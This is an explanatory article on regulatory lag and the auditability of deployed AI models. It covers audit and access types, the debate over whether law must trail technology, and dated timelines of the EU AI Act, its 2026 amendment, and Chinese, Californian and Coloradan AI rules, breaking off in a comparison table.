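# Regulatory lag and the auditability of deployed AI models

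## What a deployed model is, what an audit is and what lag means

Regulatory lag is the time between a technical change that calls for a rule and when an authority enforces a fitting rule. The pacing problem is the stronger claim that technology changes faster than law can, so the gap between them grows. Auditability is the ability of someone outside a company to check its AI model against a stated criterion and reach a finding that others can rely on. Regulatory lag and auditability are connected when a law depends on such a check. For example, a ban on discriminatory hiring software does little for applicants if nobody can find out whether a given product discriminates.

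A deployed model is an AI model in real use, together with the instructions, filters and tools around it. Many are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Most people use such a model through another firm's product rather than directly from the company that trained it.

### From developer to employer

Software that ranks job applicants is a typical case. A developer such as OpenAI or Google trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it over the internet. A vendor builds the model into a recruitment product. An employer buys the product and uses its rankings to decide whom to interview.

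In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined such a CV-screening tool with a bank's software and compliance teams. In their design, the software extracts education and work history from each CV, converts the text into a list of numbers, does the same with the job description and scores how closely the two lists match. A recruiter receives the shortlist and makes the final decision. A language model can do several of these steps at once, which makes it harder to tell which step caused a low score.

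The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, has a term for each company in the chain. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the vendor is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model, here the vendor, and "user" for the employer.

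Each successive party in the chain receives less information about the model. The developer knows how it trained the model. The vendor receives only part of the documentation that EU regulators can demand, and trade secrecy may reduce that part further. The employer gets instructions for use and sees the scores. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, which the employer has to assemble from the information it received. Punzi and colleagues point out that the vendor is nonetheless legally responsible for showing that the product complies. Their argument is based on a reading of the law and a model system, and they have not yet tested it in a working recruitment department. The developer also lacks some information, because the employer knows best how it will use the tool and what the consequences of a failure would be. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* therefore concludes that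 no single actor has all the relevant information.

A large neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, consists of billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts these weights until the network produces the desired outputs, so no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Even the developer can read every weight and still be unable to say why the network gave one applicant a lower score than another. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of hiring, where it may be difficult to assess whether a decision has treated someone unfairly.

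### What can change after a check

Suppose an auditor tests the hiring tool in March and finds no bias. By June the developer may have retrained the model, which alters the weights, or compressed it to cut running costs. The developer or the vendor may have rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request and that users normally cannot see. Either may have adjusted the filters, separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs. The vendor may have connected a new tool, such as a search engine or a database of past hires. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, also include changes to routing, the mechanism that determines which of several models answers a request. They call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users get and nobody discloses it.

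System prompts are hard to audit because they come in layers. The developer writes one and the vendor another, neither necessarily sees the other's, and the applicant sees none. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models demographic information about 50 groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then described the groups and ranked them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. Moving the information between the two places was enough to change both the descriptions and the rankings. An auditor who tests the model without the vendor's instructions is therefore not testing the deployed product.

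A developer can change a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall traced one name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also examined nine developers that sell access to their models. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering requests was the one in the safety report.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tried to repeat an audit of four models after a year. In September 2025, Facchini had the models decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to reach it. The fourth, under the same name and with identical prompts, showed a different overall pattern of bias. Its premium for founders from elite universities had shrunk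 by about a fifth. The evidence for change comes from a joint test of all nine measured effects, since no single effect passed the strictest test on its own. What the provider had altered cannot be determined from the outputs. The study covered venture investment, but an employer that buys access to a model depends on the provider in the same way.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct audit conclusion about the most advanced models may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It says each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met.

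### The four intervals of lag

Economists long ago divided policy delay into parts. Milton Friedman, whom *Fiscal Monetary Activism: Some Analytical Issues* quotes, separated the time a government needs to recognise a problem, the time it then needs to act and the time before the action has effects. With legislation the last of these divides again, because a law usually has a start date and enforcement may come later still. Regulatory lag thus has four intervals:

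- noticing, from the technical change until lawmakers or officials recognise the problem
- adoption, from that recognition until they adopt a rule
- application, from adoption until companies have to comply
- enforcement, from that date until an authority acts against companies that do not comply

Each of these delays can be long while the others are short. Reporters might expose a biased hiring tool within weeks of its launch, but a parliament might then spend three years on a bill. A city council could pass an ordinance in a month but give companies two years to prepare. A rule can also apply immediately but go unenforced because the responsible authority employs nobody who can test software.

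A figure for the lag needs a defined start and end. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts about 610 days from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024. It adds 24 months until the Act was due to apply generally, under the timetable in place before the EU postponed parts of it in 2026. Neither figure covers enforcement, and the 610 days combine the time taken to notice a problem with the time taken to adopt a law. The 610 days also depend on the choice of ChatGPT's release as the starting point.

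*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, divides lag differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lag. Observational lag corresponds roughly to noticing, and the article proposes measuring it by the delay in reporting. Distributive lag, the delay in adjusting to who gains and who loses, goes beyond regulatory lag as defined above.

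### Kinds of rule

The length of the lag also depends on what counts as a rule. Five kinds recur in AI policy:

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone within its scope, and changing it usually takes another vote.
- A secondary rule fills in the detail of a statute. A ministry or agency issues it under a power that the statute grants, and it binds too.
- A technical standard is a specification, usually from a standards organisation, of how to build or test something. Companies may generally ignore it, but under EU law a company that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a legal presumption that it complies.
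- A code of practice describes measures by which companies can meet a legal duty. The EU's code for general-purpose models is voluntary, and Punzi and colleagues describe it as a transitional tool in the absence of harmonised standards. A developer that stays out has to demonstrate compliance in another way.
- A voluntary pledge is a promise that no statute compels. In the EU's AI Pact, the European Commission invites companies to meet the AI Act's key obligations ahead of time.

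Authorities also publish guidelines, which explain how they interpret a statute but add no duties to it. Lawyers call statutes and secondary rules hard law and most of the rest soft law. Soft law can arrive years earlier, but Punzi and colleagues point out that it leaves companies wide discretion and makes practice uneven. Most makers of a technology may therefore have signed a pledge about it while no statute covers it.

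### Kinds of check

People use the word "audit" loosely for several activities. If the vendor of the hiring tool publishes a statement that men and women receive similar scores, that is a disclosure, even if nobody has checked it. If someone runs a thousand test CVs through the tool and records the scores, that is an evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define broadly as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An audit goes further by comparing evidence with a stated criterion and reaching a finding that others can rely on.

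An audit's result can depend on the criterion it uses. US courts have used the program COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups, which is another accepted definition of fairness. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses this dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has fixed the criterion beforehand.

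An inspection differs from an audit in its legal force, because a public authority uses statutory powers to demand records, access or answers. In an incident report, a company tells an authority that something has gone wrong. Such reports can cover only failures that somebody noticed, so a company may never report a subtle bias in rankings.

By convention, a first-party audit is a company's audit of its own product. A second-party audit is an audit by a contractual partner, such as an employer that tests the product before buying it, or by someone the partner hires. A third-party audit is an audit by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes these categories and adds that work by journalists, academics and non-profit groups does not conventionally count as auditing, although it has exposed serious faults in AI systems.

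Definitions differ on whether an auditor under contract to the developer counts as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a consulting firm with such a contract as a second-party auditor and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Under the conventional scheme, the same firm can be a third party. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "third-party audit" alone who paid for the audit.

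### What an auditor can see

Auditors also differ in what a company lets them examine. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took over the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing, and added "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built and deployed the system. Brundage and colleagues list such sources in detail, among them documents, logs and interviews with staff. Applied to the hiring tool, the kinds of access look like this:

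| Access | What the auditor gets | One thing it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs, nothing more | Whether a score moves when only the name on a CV changes |
| Grey-box | Also sees partial internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Whether the model was nearly undecided about a rejected applicant |
| White-box | Inspects the weights and internal values, and can retrain the model | Whether the internal values track an applicant's sex when the CV does not state it |
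| Documents | Reads test reports, design records and system prompts | Whether the vendor's own tests had found a bias before launch |
| Logs | Reads records of events and changes in the running system | Which version of the model scored a particular applicant |
| Staff | Interviews engineers, managers and recruiters | Whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking |

Authors define these categories slightly differently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. Black-box access lets the auditor test cases that have not yet arisen, an advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses. But it does not show which part of the system produced a result. If the tool returns no score for a CV, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

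Companies have a reason to hold back the stronger forms of access, because each brings an outsider closer to rebuilding the product. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams usually have white-box access, hired third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users usually have only black-box access.

Some facts about a deployed model are available only from interviews, though interviews may look like the weakest source in the table. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) studied both the provider of a recruitment tool and an employer about to adopt it. Its main source on the employer was ten interviews with recruiters, managers and technical staff. The study needed two separate models of how the employer hired, one for executives and one for high-volume recruitment,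 although both broadly followed the same standard procedure.

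## Arguments for and against the view that law must trail technology

Both sides agree that laws often arrive after the technology they govern. Theorists of regulatory lag mostly argue that this delay follows from how technology develops and how lawmaking works, so more diligent officials could shorten it but never remove it. Critics reply that much of the delay is a choice, and that plenty of existing law needs no updating.

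### Why control tends to come late

The best-known argument that law must trail technology is the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people are rarely able to change a technology at the same time as they know its harms. In its early years a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify the change. Once the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

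*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates Collingridge's dilemma as a formal argument that a government cannot control a technology by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them. Early forecasts are unreliable, and by the time the consequences appear, other technologies have come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become hard.

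Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, rather than concluding that control was hopeless. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that later authors often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of the work, including its advice to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units over a few very large ones.

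A 2009 book by the American writer Larry Downes, quoted by the blog Technology Liberation Front, states that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". If that is right, the gap must widen, because incremental change cannot keep up with exponential change. The slowness of law is partly deliberate. A 2008 post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that judges apply old precedents to new facts, and legislatures deliberate to curb passion and overreaction. That works well while society changes gradually. In a talk about the same ideas, *The Laws of Disruption*, Downes described users who post music files without knowing whether the law allows it. He nonetheless mostly welcomed the gap between law and technology.

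In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) added that law is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often gridlocked, courts are slow, and rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that it has accumulated so many procedural steps that agencies put off updating their rules. Marchant expects the resulting gap between technology and law, known as the pacing problem, to leave some issues under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

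Many examples support the view that law trails technology. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that many substances do so at high enough doses, yet Congress did not change the rule until 1996. In 2001 the appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case had to judge conduct from six years earlier, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes a 2016 speech on drones in which the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration said that innovation moves "at the speed of imagination" and government at the speed of government. But writers pick such cases because the law was late, so the cases cannot show how often it was on time or whether the gap is growing.

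### Forty years of catching up

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of experience in controlling environmental and safety risks. It concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but that the bleakest version of the dilemma is wrong. Governments let companies put millions of polluting cars on the road before making them cut emissions, but the controls did catch up.

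The article attributes most of the successes to familiar causes of harm. Even a revolutionary new engine emits known chemicals that behave in known ways, so regulators can anticipate much of the damage. Accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power are hard to predict, but regulation succeeded there because a limited number of competent operators run these technologies, with several layers of protection against any single failure. The article also considers risks easier to handle when they arise in scientific research, before anyone deploys the technology.

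Technologies have been harder to control when the cause of harm was new, when the danger depended on how people responded to the invention, or when the technology was a diffuse, loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI models seem to fit the last description. A hiring tool is a mixed case, because discrimination is a familiar harm even when nobody can say how the model produced it. Croy similarly argues that knowledge of a technology's consequences comes in degrees, since the consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908.

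The UCLA article is optimistic, but it counts catching up as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Its discussion is mainly conceptual, and it does not measure how long any of the delays lasted.

### Four legal problems instead of one race

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects to the idea that law and technology are in a race. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) argues that this idea assumes each has a measurable stage of progress, and that nobody has explained why that makes sense. A computer chip can be twice as fast as its predecessor, but there is no comparable way to measure how advanced a statute is relative to a chip.

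Bennett Moses asks instead why new technology causes legal trouble at all. The answer is that some inventions let people do things they could not do before, in a world whose rules assumed they could not. An electric can opener saves time but requires no change in the law. In vitro fertilisation created an embryo outside the body, which no existing rule had in view. The article distinguishes four kinds of problem, and AI supplies an example of each:

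- New conduct may need a special law. No general statute obliged the companies training the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so California passed one in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53.
- It may be uncertain how an existing rule applies. Long (2026), in *AI v. the Law*, notes that a lower US federal court has ruled on whether scraping material from the internet is "fair use" under copyright law, but the Supreme Court has not.
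- A rule may cover too much or too little. Some US bills impose duties on any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that many more models than the drafters intended have passed that limit or soon will.
- A rule may lose its premise. Suppose a banking rule accepts a customer's recorded voice as proof of identity. It assumes that only the customer can produce that voice, and AI voice cloning has made the assumption false.

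These problems need different remedies. A court can settle an uncertainty without a new statute, but a rule whose premise no longer holds needs to be repealed or replaced. Passing laws faster would help mainly where special laws are needed, and haste could create more rules that cover too much or too little.

Legal rules can become obsolete for reasons other than technology. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviewed 62 scholarly works that call some legal rule obsolete, and about a third of them did not mention technological change as a relevant cause. Salvador distinguishes obsolescence, the condition of a particular rule, from regulatory lag, a process. A rule can become obsolete because people stop obeying or enforcing it, because its method no longer achieves its aim, because the aim has become moot, or because applying it now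 does unexpected harm. The scholars who first worried about obsolescence, in the 1930s, had a different complaint from Marchant's. They thought legislatures were good at passing new laws and bad at removing old ones.

### Objections to the pacing problem

*Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (Aspray and Doty, 2023) is the most systematic review of the debate. It sets out 12 arguments for the thesis and seven criticisms of it, four brief and three extended. The 12 arguments point to particular weaknesses of policy making, with the United States as the main example. Gridlock in Congress, for instance, is a problem of one legislature at one time. If lag comes from such weaknesses, it would be common but not inevitable, because other countries may escape some of it and reform could reduce it in the United States.

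Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, rejects the premise that technology leads and law follows. She disputes the common view of science and technology as higher authorities than law, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026). In her view, law has been shaping technology all along. You On AI's online guide *The Law-Lag Narrative* applies the point to AI. Copyright law affected which texts developers could train on, securities and tax law affected how they raised money, and immigration law affected whom they could hire.

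Jasanoff also argues that the idea of law lagging behind technology serves as an excuse for inaction. If law can never keep up, legislators have a reason not to try, and the experts who build a technology can offer to supervise themselves. The main historical example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists drew up safety guidelines for their own experiments in combining DNA from different organisms. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), by Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, argues that for many American biomedical scientists, successful self-regulation was a way to head off legislation, and that it worked. The conference concentrated on accidental escapes from laboratories and left out ethics and biological weapons. It also did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later became the centre of a long international conflict over genetically modified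 crops. In an earlier essay, *Governing innovation*, Jasanoff recalls asking law students in the spring of 2009 whether they would ever say no to an innovation. The question stunned the class, even though unregulated financial inventions had helped to cause the recession they were living through.

The Asilomar case shows that an industry or profession can benefit from the absence of law and work to prolong it. Even so, lawmakers may not have been able to write a good statute in 1975, so the claim that law must trail technology could be true even when it suits the people who make it.

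*Three short responses to the pacing problem*, a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, disputes the view that law must trail technology. It argues that inventions cannot outrun society's ability to adapt, because that ability limits how fast they spread. This may hold for products that people choose to buy, but it is less convincing for models used in hiring, because job applicants have no say in whether an employer uses one.

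### What existing law already covers

Much of the law never mentions any technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules on harm, contract and crime can handle AI as well as they handled earlier inventions: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." Dickinson and Frazier note that liability for defamation depends on whether someone culpably released a damaging falsehood and has never required that a human wrote it, and that if an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask the usual questions about defective design, inadequate warnings and careless operation. The same reasoning covers the hiring tool. US federal law has banned racial discrimination in employment since 1964, and the ban still applies when an employer uses software.

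For such harms, regulatory lag has no adoption interval, because the rule predates the technology. The enforcement interval remains and may be long, because a rejected applicant needs evidence that the tool discriminated and may not even know that a model scored the CV. Dickinson and Frazier reply that courts have long dealt with complex machinery and medicines by easing the burden of proof. Under one old doctrine, a court may infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it. But this does not help people who never learn that they have a case. General law also acts mostly after an injury, which is a weakness where the injury would be very large.

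### Whether to wait or act early

If general law covers the familiar harms, lawmakers have less reason to hurry with special rules. Dickinson and Frazier argue that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting, and that "doing nothing may be the best option of all". Their main reason is that statutes are hard to undo. Companies reorganise their business around a new law, some of them acquire an interest in keeping it, and it stays in force even if it works badly. Mistakes made in a large market can also spread to others. California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabrics in effect became a national standard before people understood the health harms of the flame-retardant chemicals. Dickinson and Frazier also warn that requiring audits without paying for experts who can evaluate them would create only the appearance of oversight. Dickinson adds that large technology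 companies are well placed to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, turned this view into a proposal in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). He asked a congressional working group for a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on AI rules. That spring Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which failed that year. Supporters wanted consistent rules across the country and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI measures and stressed that states could still pass rules that did not single out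 a technology.

Opponents of the moratorium argued that the harms had already begun. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) list energy demand that overrides households' needs, violations of creators' copyright, mass unemployment and new kinds of psychosis. Some of these harms are much better documented than others, but Sanders and Schneier's argument about institutions does not depend on all of them. They argue that stopping the states from acting when Congress seems unable to act means that nobody will.

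Others argue for early action on Collingridge's grounds that intervention is easiest while a technology is young. Thierer's 2018 post on Technology Liberation Front cites several of them, including the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who prefers "upstream" management to rules that arrive after a technology is entrenched or something major has gone wrong. Thierer objects that such authors rarely provide a detailed blueprint. That is a fair complaint about many of them, but it does not rebut the argument that intervention becomes harder once a technology is entrenched.

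*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. It shares the doubts about early rules, citing a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But it also argues that a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late, because hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large sums on the ability to regulate well. Winter and Bullock think that people who want to leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful. Their own argument depends on the assumption that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years.

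### The evidence dilemma

In November 2026 Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere described the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Their report, *Trust but Verify*, argues that AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench ineffective policies, while a delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that Collingridge feared a harmful technology, rather than a bad policy, would become too hard to change.

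The report also treats the lack of evidence as something a law can remedy, and presents SB 53 as an example. The law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, so government bodies can check the companies' claims. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write later rules. This weakens one argument for delay, since lawmakers learn little by waiting if companies keep the relevant facts to themselves. This approach works only if the disclosures are accurate and someone can check them.

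### The cost of waiting: an illustration

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose an AI product does €10 million of harm a year, and a well-fitting rule would prevent all of it. Lawmakers can adopt a rule now, with some chance that it fits badly, or wait three years for one that certainly fits. Waiting costs 3 × €10 million = €30 million. A badly fitting rule costs €50 million in total, including any harm it fails to prevent.

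If *p* is the chance of a bad fit, acting now has an expected cost of 50*p*. That is less than 30 as long as *p* is below 30/50, or 60%. Lawmakers should therefore act now even if the rule is slightly more likely to fail than to work. Making the rule cheap to repeal reduces the cost of a bad fit and raises the limit:

| Assumption | Acting now is better if the chance of a bad fit is below |
|---|---|
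| A bad fit costs 50 | 60% |
| Easier repeal cuts that cost to 40 | 75% |
| Easier repeal cuts it to 30 | 100% |
| Easier repeal cuts it to 40, but regular reviews add 5 to the cost of any rule adopted now | 62.5% |
| Repeal is very hard, so a bad fit costs 100 | 30% |

Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, are one way to make repeal easy. The row with the reviews reflects Croy's objection to Collingridge that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that early on nobody knows how much of that ability is worth paying for. In that row, the cost of the reviews offsets most of the advantage.

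The example understates the expected loss from waiting because it assumes that a rule made after three years will be good. If that rule still had a 20% chance of fitting badly, with the same loss of 50, the expected loss from waiting would be 30 + 10 = 40. Acting now would then make sense if the chance of a bad fit were below 80%, rather than 60%. However, a shorter wait would strengthen the case for waiting. If lawmakers could learn what they need in one year, the loss from waiting would be only 10, and acting now would make sense only if the chance of a bad fit were below 20%.

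Dickinson and Frazier would estimate that a bad rule does a lot of harm, while Sanders and Schneier would estimate that each year of waiting does. Arguments about the nature of law or technology cannot settle who is right. Dates show how long the wait is, but finding out how much harm occurs in the meantime requires examining deployed models to see what they do to the people they affect.

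## How long AI laws have taken, by dates and documents

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Act entered into force 1,198 days after the proposal and 610 days after ChatGPT's release. Most published figures for the speed of AI law depend on which starting date is used.

### The AI Act, stage by stage

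Most of the dates below appear in Marcelin (2026), *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The last two rows give the dates lawmakers set in 2026, with the original dates in brackets.

| Event | Date | Days after the proposal | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 | −588 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 588 | 0 |
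| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | 610 |
| First bans on AI practices apply | 2 February 2025 | 1,383 | 795 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 | 976 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 1,341 |
| High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2026) | 2,416 | 1,828 |
| High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (2 August 2027) | 2,660 | 2,072 |

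The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models 1,341 days after ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force after 610 of those days. The other 731 were waiting periods set by the Act, which gave developers a year to comply and made the Commission wait another year before it could fine them. For hiring tools, two thirds of the time between ChatGPT's release and the start of the high-risk rules falls after entry into force. The time lawmakers gave companies and authorities to prepare therefore accounts for more of the lag than the negotiations after ChatGPT's release.

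The 2021 proposal is a poor starting point for measuring how long the general-purpose duties took. The Commission's text sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Although the bill was early, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, in response to later events.

### The late standards

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are broad, and companies were supposed to learn how to meet them from harmonised standards. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

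The Commission renewed its request in the second quarter of 2025. Marcelin gives the new deadline as August 2025, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the committee that writes the standards, gives August 2026. The committee missed both dates. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the original request, and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development that month, and the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

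The slides, dated September 2025, show that the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The high-risk rules were to take effect in August 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to apply the standards before then.

The committee explained that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Participants from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. In a post for the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, Adam Leon Smith also describes heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith regards these disputes as a real conflict between meeting the August 2026 date and producing sound standards that most participants accept.

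A draft CEN or CENELEC standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the vote, and that the committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. They called this an exceptional and temporary measure. It saves time, but the first version may be published with known objections unresolved.

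After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of compliance only once a reference to it appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. CADE, a civil society alliance, reported in *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* that several standards would probably arrive only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting interim guidelines in case they took even longer.

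The Commission also fell behind schedule, missing the 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that this was the Commission's second missed deadline and that several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act.

### The regulation that moved the dates

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025) was meant to amend the AI Act before the high-risk rules applied. It became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

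The regulation's text in the Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July. The European Parliament (2026) also dates its vote to 16 June. Marcelin gives the adoption date as 29 May, which may be a slip for 29 June, since the negotiators had only reached a provisional deal in May, according to a notice on PubAffairs Bruxelles. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied to hiring tools.

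In the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles, lawmakers cite the late standards, the lack of alternative guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. They also argue that keeping the old date could have significantly increased companies' costs. The regulation postpones the rules by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers change the dates again.

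The wait may be much longer for many products. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it can keep selling it to private employers without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. That deadline is more than nine years after the Commission's proposal.

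The same regulation also adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, 378 days after the Commission published its proposal. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, states that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force, but one existing duty became lighter. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

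In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo's underlying objection is that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. The more hopeful official explanation implies that the rules will work once the standards exist. If Raposo is right, the EU will still lack a suitable rule in December 2027, even if the date is not postponed again.

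### China, California and Colorado

China acted much sooner after ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023, 132 days after the release. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August, 258 days after the release. The measures are not directly comparable with the AI Act because no legislature had to vote on them. The regulator and six other agencies issued them as secondary rules under existing statutes.

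The agencies still revised the text. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, whereas the final version calls for effective measures to improve the data. China could also build on its earlier provisions on "deep synthesis", which cover software that generates text, images or voices. These were adopted on 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023. ChatGPT's release, which many writers use as the starting point for measuring regulatory lag, came five days after their adoption.

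It is hard to say how long California's SB 53 took to adopt, because the process has several possible starting points. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it 265 days later, on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener added the most important part, the transparency duties for large developers, only in July 2025, so that part was adopted in less than three months. He had also written a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Measured from the introduction of that bill on 7 February 2024, adoption took 600 days.

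Colorado adopted its AI law very quickly but delayed applying it. Legislators introduced the bill, which covers AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, on 10 April 2024, and the governor signed it 37 days later. The law was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026.

The table compares these laws with the two EU regulations. The adoption period runs from the formal start to signature or publication, and the application period runs from then to the first date companies were due to comply.

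| Law | Formal start | Days to adoption | First application date | Days from adoption to application | Did the date hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 93 | 15 August 2023 | 33 | Yes |
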